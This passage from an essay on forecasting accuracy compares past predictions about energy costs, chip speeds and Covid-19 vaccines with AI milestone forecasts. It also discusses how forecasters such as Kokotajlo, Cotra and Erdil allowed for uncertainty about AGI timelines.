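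Experts may also have kept their boldest forecasts to themselves. Ajay Gambhir, a climate economist, told Quartz that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that fast.

In the newest review, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) found that solar modules have become about 12% cheaper every year since 1990, and that the rest of the installation, such as wiring, labor and permits, has kept pace. They judge that trend forecasts of renewable costs have been quite accurate, while the big energy models substantially overestimated costs. Those models are now much closer to the trend, but about 85% of their scenarios still put solar costs above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast, apparently because many start from out-of-date prices.

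Baumgärtner and Farmer note that the cost of solar power fell about 1,000-fold between 1957 and 2005, before Chinese manufacturers mattered much. It has fallen about tenfold since. That is about 13% a year before 2005 and about 11% a year since, so a forecaster who ignored China and extended the earlier trend would have expected a somewhat larger fall than the one that happened. China's entry into the market, which people often credit for cheap solar power, therefore doesn't look like a large and helpful surprise.

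Much of the evidence for trend forecasts comes from one group of researchers. Farmer helped develop the method and co-wrote the 2013 test, and Way worked on both the 2021 comparison and the 2022 study. Their data are good, but the technologies they tested are probably a favorable sample, because people rarely keep decades of cost records for a product that never got cheaper and didn't sell.

### Trends that stopped

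Wind power is a warning that falling costs can slow down. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen in almost three decades. They suggest that turbines got cheaper per kilowatt by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install. If a wind farm costs $50 for turbines and $50 for everything else, then after 20 years of 4% cuts the turbines cost $22 and everything else still costs $50. The total cost fell by 2% a year at the start, but now falls by only about 1.2%. In 1980 wind power cost less than a tenth as much as solar power, and now it costs slightly more.

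Nuclear reactors did worse, becoming more expensive in several countries as builders gained experience, although South Korea was an exception, as *The structure of technological learning* notes. Designs grew larger and more complicated, safety rules changed during construction, and builders seldom repeated the same plant often enough to get good at it. Two reactors in Georgia that entered service in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion.

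Processor clock speed, which sets how many steps a chip takes each second, is an even clearer example. Desktop chips went from about 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling roughly every two years, and Intel talked of reaching 10 gigahertz within a few more years. Each generation of smaller transistors had been able to run at a lower voltage, which kept the heat under control. Around 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because the tiny transistors leaked current, and faster chips would have overheated. Twenty more years of the old trend would have produced chips of nearly 4,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop chips today run at about 6 gigahertz.

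The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so a forecaster who extended that trend in 2004 would have been right. Clock speed had an equally impressive record, but a forecast that extended its trend would have been badly wrong. Past data alone couldn't show which trend would last. Forecasters also needed to know why clock speed had been rising and whether that cause could continue.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then.

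### Vaccine forecasts in 2020

Before 2020, the fastest-developed vaccine for a new target was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Many others took ten years or more. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020. Britain authorized the vaccine made by Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech on 2 December, and the United States followed on 11 December, eleven months after the sequence appeared.

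In the spring, experts usually estimated that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, and *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) repeats that estimate. Many people considered even that timeline reckless. The table also includes a statement by Anthony Fauci, then the US government's leading infectious-disease scientist, from the timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*, and a forecast reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020).

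| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Fauci | May 2020 | An effective vaccine within one or two years | December 2020 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Superforecasters at Good Judgment | May 2020 | 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021 | Happened | |
| Albert Bourla, head of Pfizer | May 2020 | A vaccine around the end of October 2020, if all goes well | December 2020 | 1.3 |
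| 28 vaccine experts | June 2020 | The general public can get a vaccine in September or October 2021 | All US adults eligible by 19 April 2021 | About 0.65 |

By 1 April 2021 Americans had received more than 150 million doses. Someone who had given even odds on that question in May 2020 would have assigned the actual outcome more than five times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is only one event, but the superforecasters had excellent records.

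The 28 experts had worked on vaccines for a median of 25 years. According to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020), they gave a median 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit. Doctors were even more pessimistic: 23% of those surveyed for *Physicians' Perspectives on COVID-19* thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

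Bourla's forecast, like those of the executives who promised driverless cars, was too early, but only by weeks. Dattani (2020) suspected that many outside forecasters had followed experts who were trying to manage expectations, and had started from the average time it takes to develop a vaccine when there is no emergency. If so, they chose the wrong reference class. Past vaccines took years partly because their makers had to raise money between trials and wait for enough people to fall ill, and neither would delay a Covid-19 vaccine much.

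### Why the vaccines came early

Scientists had done much of the work before the pandemic. From research on SARS and MERS, two related diseases, they knew that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. They had also learned how to hold that protein in the right shape. An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce the protein briefly, so the immune system learns to recognize it. To target a new virus, a company mostly has to change those instructions. Moderna had its design within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and a volunteer received the first dose in March 2020.

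The companies also cut the waiting between trials. A developer normally tests safety in a few dozen people, then the dose in a few hundred, then effectiveness in thousands, and stops after each stage to study the results and find money for the next. Pfizer and BioNTech merged their last two stages into one trial, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Meanwhile, companies manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and would have thrown them away if it had failed. Governments were willing to cover much of that risk because even a few weeks of pandemic cost far more.

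High infection rates made the final trials quick, because such trials end when enough volunteers have caught the disease. Pfizer's had about 44,000 volunteers, half of whom received a placebo. By mid-November 170 had caught Covid-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). If the virus had been spreading at a tenth of the rate, the trial would have taken about ten times as long to reach 170 cases. Developers of Zika vaccines had faced this problem a few years earlier, when the epidemic faded before they could find out whether their vaccines worked.

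Most of these advantages were public knowledge by May 2020, including the earlier research, the overlapping trials and the government money. Forecasters seem to have given them too little weight and so overestimated how long a vaccine would take, the reverse of the planning fallacy. The real surprises were how well the vaccine worked and how steeply infections rose in the fall. US regulators had asked for a vaccine that prevented at least 50% of cases, and no country had ever approved an mRNA vaccine for people.

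### Why bad surprises caused little delay

The Covid-19 vaccine effort ran into many unexpected problems. AstraZeneca paused its trial in September and Johnson & Johnson paused its own in October, each to investigate an illness in a volunteer. The University of Queensland abandoned its vaccine in December because it caused false positive HIV tests in some recipients. Pfizer halved its production target for 2020, from 100 million doses to 50 million. US officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December but reached about 3 million.

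The setbacks in the trials didn't delay the first vaccine, because the world needed only one of many candidates to succeed. If six companies each have an independent 25% chance of finishing by December, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75^6, or about 82%. ITER, by contrast, can't start until every section of its vessel is in place. If six suppliers each have an independent 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that all six do is only 53%. Officials were too optimistic about delivering the vaccine, which was more like building ITER because factories, freezers, trucks and clinics all had to work.

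Parallel attempts help less if they can all fail for the same reason. Nearly all the leading Covid-19 vaccines targeted the spike protein, and if that had been the wrong target, they would all have failed. Several companies are now racing to build AGI with similar methods. If one has bad luck, another may still succeed, but an obstacle they all share could stop every one of them.

In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Trials in people began in 1987, so the delay ratio for testing was only about 1.6. But more than 40 years after Heckler's forecast, no HIV vaccine has won approval, despite many candidates and billions of dollars in spending. HIV is hard to vaccinate against because it mutates very fast and hides inside immune cells, and the immune system almost never clears it. By contrast, most people who caught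 Covid-19 recovered within weeks, so vaccine makers knew from early 2020 that the immune system could beat the virus.

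## AI milestones before AGI

AI researchers have forecast progress in their field since the 1950s. Their most famous forecasts from the last century gave dates that were far too early, but most of those that came due in the past few years gave dates that were too late.

### Forecasts that were too early

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a delay ratio of about 4. In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is close to AGI. The ratio for that forecast is already above 3. Simon had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, and he expected other kinds of thinking to follow soon, but he had no measured trend to extend.

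In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that matching a human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He extrapolated from the long fall in the price of computing and predicted that a $10 million machine would reach that speed before 2010. Virginia Tech built one from Apple desktop computers in 2003 for about $5 million. Moravec had been slightly too cautious about the hardware, but fast hardware was not enough to make a machine think. Erdil made a similar objection in 2023 to forecasts based on the growth of computing power. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common by 2038, so that forecast may still come true.

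In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is just part of a radiologist's work.

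Ajeya Cotra made a smaller mistake of the same kind. About a year after the 2023 dialogue, she wrote that she had once again overestimated how much people who aren't programmers would use AI. She had expected an agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop well enough for her to use it before AI could do coding tasks that take a person over an hour, but the coding came first. OpenAI released a general agent in July 2025 and advertised it with a travel booking, but such agents struggled to attract many users that year, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

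AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI. By September, it had settled five of its eleven predictions, and only one had come true. The misses were Hinton's forecast and three for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. This low score is weak evidence about forecasts in general, because loud predictions tend to be bold.

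The grading is also debatable. *AI 2027* described the AIs of 2025 as functioning more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage of their own scenario as fairly accurate. But the Ledger gave a failing grade to a very similar prediction for 2025 by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### Forecasts that were too late

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
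| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | A computer beats the best humans at Go in perhaps 100 years | March 2016 | About 0.2 |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | The same, in maybe 10 years | March 2016 | About 0.2 |
| Professional forecasters | August 2021 | AI scores 52% on the MATH benchmark in June 2025 | 50% in June 2022 | About 0.2 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold in 2035 | July 2025 | About 0.2 |
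| AI experts | 2022 | AI wins Olympiad gold in 2030 | July 2025 | About 0.4 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2023 | AI may win Olympiad gold in five years | July 2025 | About 0.3 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2023 | Single labs may earn about $30 billion a year in ten years | Spring 2026 | About 0.2 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026, if the proof holds | About 0.06 |

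Go is a board game with far more possible positions than chess. In 2014, one of the best Go programs, written by Rémi Coulom, still needed a four-stone head start to beat a top professional. Less than two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

The MATH benchmark is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics contests. The best models solved about 7% of them when the benchmark came out in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict later scores. They predicted about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, and Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a benchmark that measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. They predicted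 70%, and the best system reached 67%.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's best high-school students get two days to solve six problems. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six in July 2025, enough for a gold medal, and OpenAI announced the same score for its own model. The 2022 forecasts in the table come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. Its AI experts gave 8.6%, almost four times as high, so the result favors their forecast.

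Paul Christiano was also wrong about this milestone. In early 2022 he put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, put it at 16% or more. The result favors Yudkowsky by two to one, about as strong as the evidence against Christiano from his lost bets on driverless cars. Christiano was too optimistic about cars but too pessimistic about mathematics, so shifting both forecasts in the same direction would not have fixed them.

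### Erdil's 2023 sketch

In his 2023 debate with Kokotajlo and Cotra, Erdil described a median future in which companies would keep building bigger models for another five to ten years, until chips and power ran short. AI might win Olympiad gold in about five years, and in ten years labs might each earn about $30 billion a year. The AI industry would then look like today's tech industry, "valuable but not economically transformative", as Habryka records. AI systems would help engineers a lot, but they would lose track of long tasks and judge poorly which research to pursue.

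Gold took 20 months instead of five years. The date for revenue depends on whether one counts annualized or actual sales. Anthropic tripled its revenue in a single quarter of 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, whose figures imply a rise from about $10 billion a year to about $30 billion by spring. Those figures are annualized, meaning the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Actual sales over twelve months would have passed $30 billion several months later, but the delay ratio would still be no more than about 0.3.

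Erdil reviewed the sketch in the spring of 2025, before the Olympiad result, in *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett. He already thought he had been too pessimistic about both mathematics and revenue. He cut his median for AI that could do any remote job from 40 years to 30, mainly because he had expected revenue growth to slow as the labs got bigger, and it had hardly slowed. He considered the progress in mathematics almost irrelevant because the economy spends very little on mathematicians.

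Other parts of the sketch describe 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on a test soon after the debate. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, thought that within four years AI would probably be able to do the work of the engineers he needed to run his experiments. Erdil thought this would probably take more than fifteen years. Coding agents can already build and run many experiments of this kind, so AI looks likely to pass the test a year before Kokotajlo's deadline.

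The timeline Kokotajlo sketched in the debate was too fast. In it, millions of people treated AI agents as coworkers by late 2025, AI did nearly all the research at the company developing it by early 2026, and superintelligence arrived by that summer. He offered it as a thought experiment, not his median forecast. He later judged that the early stages had arrived some months late, and superintelligence did not arrive in the summer of 2026. His median for AGI at the time of the debate was 2027, which has not yet passed.

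### The surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. She invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply (median) | Machines could do every occupation (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352, from two conferences | 2061 | 2138 |
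| 2022 | About 740, from the same two | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778, from six | 2047 | 2116 |

The "every task" and occupation questions are nearly the same, but they gave dates 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. People who answered the occupation question were first asked when machines could take over several particular jobs, which may have brought to mind difficulties that "every task" did not. Whatever the reason, gaps this large mean that many respondents can't have had a settled view.

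The dates also moved a lot between surveys. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were only 14 months apart, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes their questions as nearly identical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier in that time, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, which may explain some of the change, but the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys probably explain more.

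Nobody can score these AGI dates yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 smaller milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the researchers' median date for each milestone with the year AI reached it. By his count, the 2016 group's dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Their median date for a passable high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right.

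He then graded the 2022 group, whose record was much worse. Nine milestones had arrived before the new median dates and none after. Eight of the nine came so early that they fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. Some had happened before the survey began. A program called Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the 2022 median for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

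Alexander's explanation is that the researchers mostly chose a wait that sounded right, such as six years for something hard but not impossible, instead of forecasting a date. The same wait would sound right in 2022 as in 2016. Between those years, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between the zero expected if the group had fixed dates in mind and the six expected if it always gave the same wait. This is a milder version of the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group did well partly because AI happened to reach many of the milestones about six years later.

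Newer models change the 2016 grades as well.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker against the best players | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
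| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, a math contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The best student had scored 90. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, the sort of result that top journals publish. The 2016 group's forecasts for these two milestones were 26 and 40 years too late. Its forecasts for laundry and Angry Birds were too early, by smaller margins, so the balanced score that impressed Alexander now looks like an average of large errors in opposite directions.

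The researchers were also bad at predicting the order of the milestones. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order. They expected AI to reach the milestone for Angry Birds, a mobile game, first. AI had not reached it when he wrote, though few well-funded labs had much reason to try.

### The last two years

In December 2024 a newer survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI seems to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the median looks far too late even if that proof fails. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former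 Google chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by December 2027.

Todd's article from October 2026 covers 18 months of forecasts of AI milestones. It compares superforecasters, the public, AI experts, the heads of AI companies and Todd himself, drawing partly on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders expected milestones too soon. What they predicted would take six months usually took between six and 18, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3, which is far better than Musk's for Starship.

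| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
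| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on the two benchmarks in the table, so typical forecasts missed by more than his did. He blames his own miss on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to its old rate. He also underestimated the importance of gains at low scores. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every three months reaches 32% within a year.

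Todd wrote in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some interest in finding that the doubters were wrong. But he reports his own errors, and two of his results favor the doubters. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

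A group of enthusiasts forecast benchmark scores much more accurately. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them young AI professionals, predicted what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
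| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Part of the error in the revenue forecasts came from the survey itself, which gave OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 as the starting point instead of the year-end total of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

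These forecasts were open for only a short time, so they mostly test whether people noticed the speed-up that began in 2024. Someone who missed it would have underestimated progress on nearly every question, so there are far fewer independent errors than there seem to be. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found errors in both directions in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

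Unlike the panels' forecasts, *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. These estimates correspond to delay ratios of roughly 1.5 and 1.3. The largest shortfall was on the bug-fixing benchmark, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By September 2026 the leading company, now Anthropic, was earning around $65 billion a year, against $38 billion in the scenario.

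Their grade for the length of coding tasks depends on which version of their forecast is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

In February they also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR put that company's total speed-up at between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, so the five-month lead is quite uncertain. If the lead is real, it matters more than any of the benchmarks, because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development.

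### What the milestones say about AGI

Someone can forecast every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about AGI, because benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so a year of benchmark results gave almost no evidence about which group was right about AGI.

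Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by letting it try problems many times and rewarding answers that a computer confirms are correct. People in the industry had hoped the resulting skill would carry over to work that is hard to check. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, it became clear during 2025 that this mostly wasn't happening. The models had become much better at mathematics, logic and coding without improving as much at other tasks.

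Erdil's theory is that AI masters impressive tasks first because evolution didn't tune people for them. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing, counting both hardware and better software, to get from the level of an average club player to that of the world champion. All those players have brains of roughly the same size, so evolution can't have tuned people for chess. Nearly everyone can assemble furniture or change plans when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution did tune those abilities and that they will be harder for machines to match. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for computers, and vice versa. Erdil concedes that this tendency has exceptions. But if it holds, computers were always likely to solve mathematicians' problems early, and the Olympiad result is weaker evidence about remote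 jobs than it seems.

The definition of AGI makes this worse, because a system that can do essentially all cognitive work has to do the tasks that are hardest for AI. The date of AGI therefore depends on the last few milestones, not the average one. The researchers in Grace's surveys could barely tell which milestones would come early, and there is little reason to think they or anyone else can predict which will come last.

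Revenue is better evidence than benchmarks, because customers rarely keep paying for something useless. Revenue also counts against a popular view that AI is getting more impressive as fast as optimists expect but more useful only as fast as skeptics expect. Even the 421 enthusiasts underestimated revenue by half. Erdil, who cares more about usefulness than almost anyone else in this debate, changed his mind mainly because of revenue.

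But AI companies still earn far less than the value of the work AGI could do. The world's workers earn very roughly $60 trillion a year, about 600 times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026. The two companies' revenue would reach that level in about six years if it tripled every year, and in about nine if it doubled. Almost no large company has ever sustained either rate, and such extrapolations can go wrong quickly. If Anthropic's revenue had kept tripling every quarter, as it did in early 2026, it would have reached about $270 billion by the end of September, four times the actual figure. The comparison could also make AGI look further away than it is. If AGI were much cheaper than the people it replaced, it could do most of the world's cognitive work while its makers earned only a small part of $60 trillion.

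## How to allow for unknown unknowns

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. All three expected surprises but disagreed about how to allow for them. A forecaster can shift the forecast, moving every date later, or spread it, making both very early and very late dates more likely.

### Adding years or multiplying them

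Cotra was the first in the debate to complain that Kokotajlo left too little room for Hofstadter's law, though Habryka's summary credits Erdil with the complaint. She found Kokotajlo's scenario plausible but only about half as likely as he did. With Christiano's lost bets on driverless cars in mind, she also suspected that Kokotajlo thought AGI was a few years away because he could see how to build it. Erdil then said the same complaint applied to Cotra's own forecast.

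Kokotajlo asked whether the other two were multiplying their forecasts to allow for delays, since he would add only about three years. Erdil said he would multiply a forecast for any technology, not just AGI, unless he had a strong reason specific to that field. The choice hardly matters for a short forecast, because adding three years to a 4-year forecast gives 7 years and doubling it gives 8. But for a 20-year forecast, adding three years gives 23 years and doubling gives 40.

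Kokotajlo had doubled part of his own forecast. He could picture AGI arriving in two years, in 2025, and doubled that to four years to get his median of 2027. He thought his early scenarios needed this correction because he had built them by imagining a series of steps. His later scenarios relied more on trends, so he didn't adjust them. He was willing to add a few more years but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

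He also expected AI to shorten some of the delays. Turning a capable model into a useful product takes a lot of tedious engineering, and an AI that could do an engineer's job could do much of it. Cotra agreed that AI companies would benefit from such systems long before the rest of the economy. But she expected a slow start, in which the companies would have to change how they worked before research sped up tenfold.

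Hofstadter's law can't explain most of the gap between the three medians. Cotra's median is more than 3 times Kokotajlo's 4 years, and Erdil's is 10 times as long. Driverless taxis took about 1.5 times as long to reach ten cities as Christiano forecast, and laser ignition took about 4 times as long as its managers planned. Starship took 14 times as long to reach orbit as Musk forecast, though his forecast was only six months.

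Erdil's forecast was decades later than Cotra's, mainly because he saw a 50% chance that the computing-power model was wrong. If he had trusted the model, he would have agreed with her. For the case where it was wrong, he assumed the sort of wait that seems reasonable for a technology that people think is possible but have no concrete plan to build. Suppose Cotra gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving within 40 years. Erdil gave it 50% overall, so he must have given it about 23% if the model was wrong.

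Erdil had an example of how such a model could mislead him. The computing power needed for AGI can be estimated by adding up all the computation evolution performed in producing human brains, and he had considered this a solid upper limit. He later realized that it ignores a selection effect, because people can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if that took extraordinary luck. The correction turned out to be unimportant, but he hadn't known that when he trusted the limit.

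Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil replied that he was essentially giving the odds at which he would bet. He put a one-in-three chance on more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175. He probably couldn't have defended those numbers in detail, because they allow for things nobody has thought of and so nobody can analyze.

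### Surprises in both directions

Cotra argued that doubt on almost any point makes AGI within four years less likely. AI might be slow to learn new skills from a few examples, behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, or take a long time to turn into useful products. Any of these problems could delay AGI past the deadline, and she saw few uncertainties that could bring it forward. Erdil asked why this wouldn't also apply to a 20-year deadline. She said it might, but that history has many more examples of big, difficult changes to society taking 20 years than taking four.

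Kokotajlo thought that humility should widen a forecast in both directions. If someone's best guess is that AGI is ten years away, more doubt should make both five years and 20 years seem more likely. He made an exception for the planning fallacy, which biases forecasts in only one direction.

Kokotajlo discussed this in *All of davidconrad's Comments + Replies* with David Conrad, a reader who had worked on civil engineering projects and consumer products. Conrad had seen people add time to their forecasts for unknown unknowns. Kokotajlo called it a huge mistake to allow only for unknown obstacles, because there are unknown accelerants too. Conrad replied that the surprises in his own work were mostly obstacles, but that with Moore's law and solar panels they seemed more balanced, or even mostly helpful. He asked what makes the difference. Kokotajlo said Conrad had just experienced the planning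 fallacy, which is a fault in how people forecast and not a fact about the world.

Kokotajlo was probably only partly right. Someone who lists steps will mostly be surprised by the steps they forgot, whatever the project, but the kind of project matters too. Bridge builders have usually chosen the quickest design they know, so few discoveries could open a bridge years early, while bad soil or a bankrupt supplier could easily delay it. AI companies try many methods at once and can copy whatever works, so a lucky discovery can speed them up much more.

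AI agents for shopping and travel were later than Cotra had expected, but by early 2025 AI had improved at programming tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. Her timeline became substantially shorter.

### Shift and spread in numbers

A lognormal forecast shows how Cotra and Kokotajlo could both be right. It treats doubt as a matter of ratios, so taking twice as long as the median or longer is exactly as likely as taking half as long or less. The chance that the event happens within t years is

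P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/M)/s)

Here T is the actual wait, M is the median and s measures the spread. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its center. For a median of 10 years and s = 0.5, the chance that the wait is 4 years or less is Φ(ln(0.4)/0.5), or Φ(−1.83), which is about 3%. About two-thirds of the probability falls between 6 and 16 years with s = 0.5, and between roughly 4 and 27 years with s = 1.

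| Forecast | Median | s | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 0.5 | 3% | 92% |
| Add 3 years to every date | 13 years | | Under 0.1% | 86% |
| Double every date | 20 years | 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| Widen only | 10 years | 1 | 18% | 76% |
| Double and widen | 20 years | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Short forecast | 3 years | 0.5 | 72% | Over 99% |
| Short forecast, widened | 3 years | 1 | 61% | 97% |

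Widening a forecast around its median moves the chance of arrival by any deadline toward 50%. If the median is 10 years, widening makes arrival within four years more than five times as likely, as Kokotajlo's argument suggests. If the median is 3 years, widening makes it less likely, as Cotra said. Kokotajlo's own median was exactly four years, so widening his forecast would have left the chance at 50%. To lower it, Cotra had to shift the median later, which required reasons to expect obstacles and not just uncertainty. She gave some, such as AI's weakness at learning new skills.

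Doubling a forecast and also widening its range can make a very early date more likely than before. In the table, the median moves from 10 years to 20, but the chance of arrival within four years rises from 3% to 5%. Only doubling the forecast practically rules out an early arrival, and not knowing what will happen doesn't justify that much confidence.

Widening the distribution also raises the average wait, even if the median stays the same, because the tail of late dates gets longer. With a median of 10 years, increasing s from 0.5 to 1 raises the average from about 11 years to 16. This may be one reason uncertainty feels like an argument for later dates.

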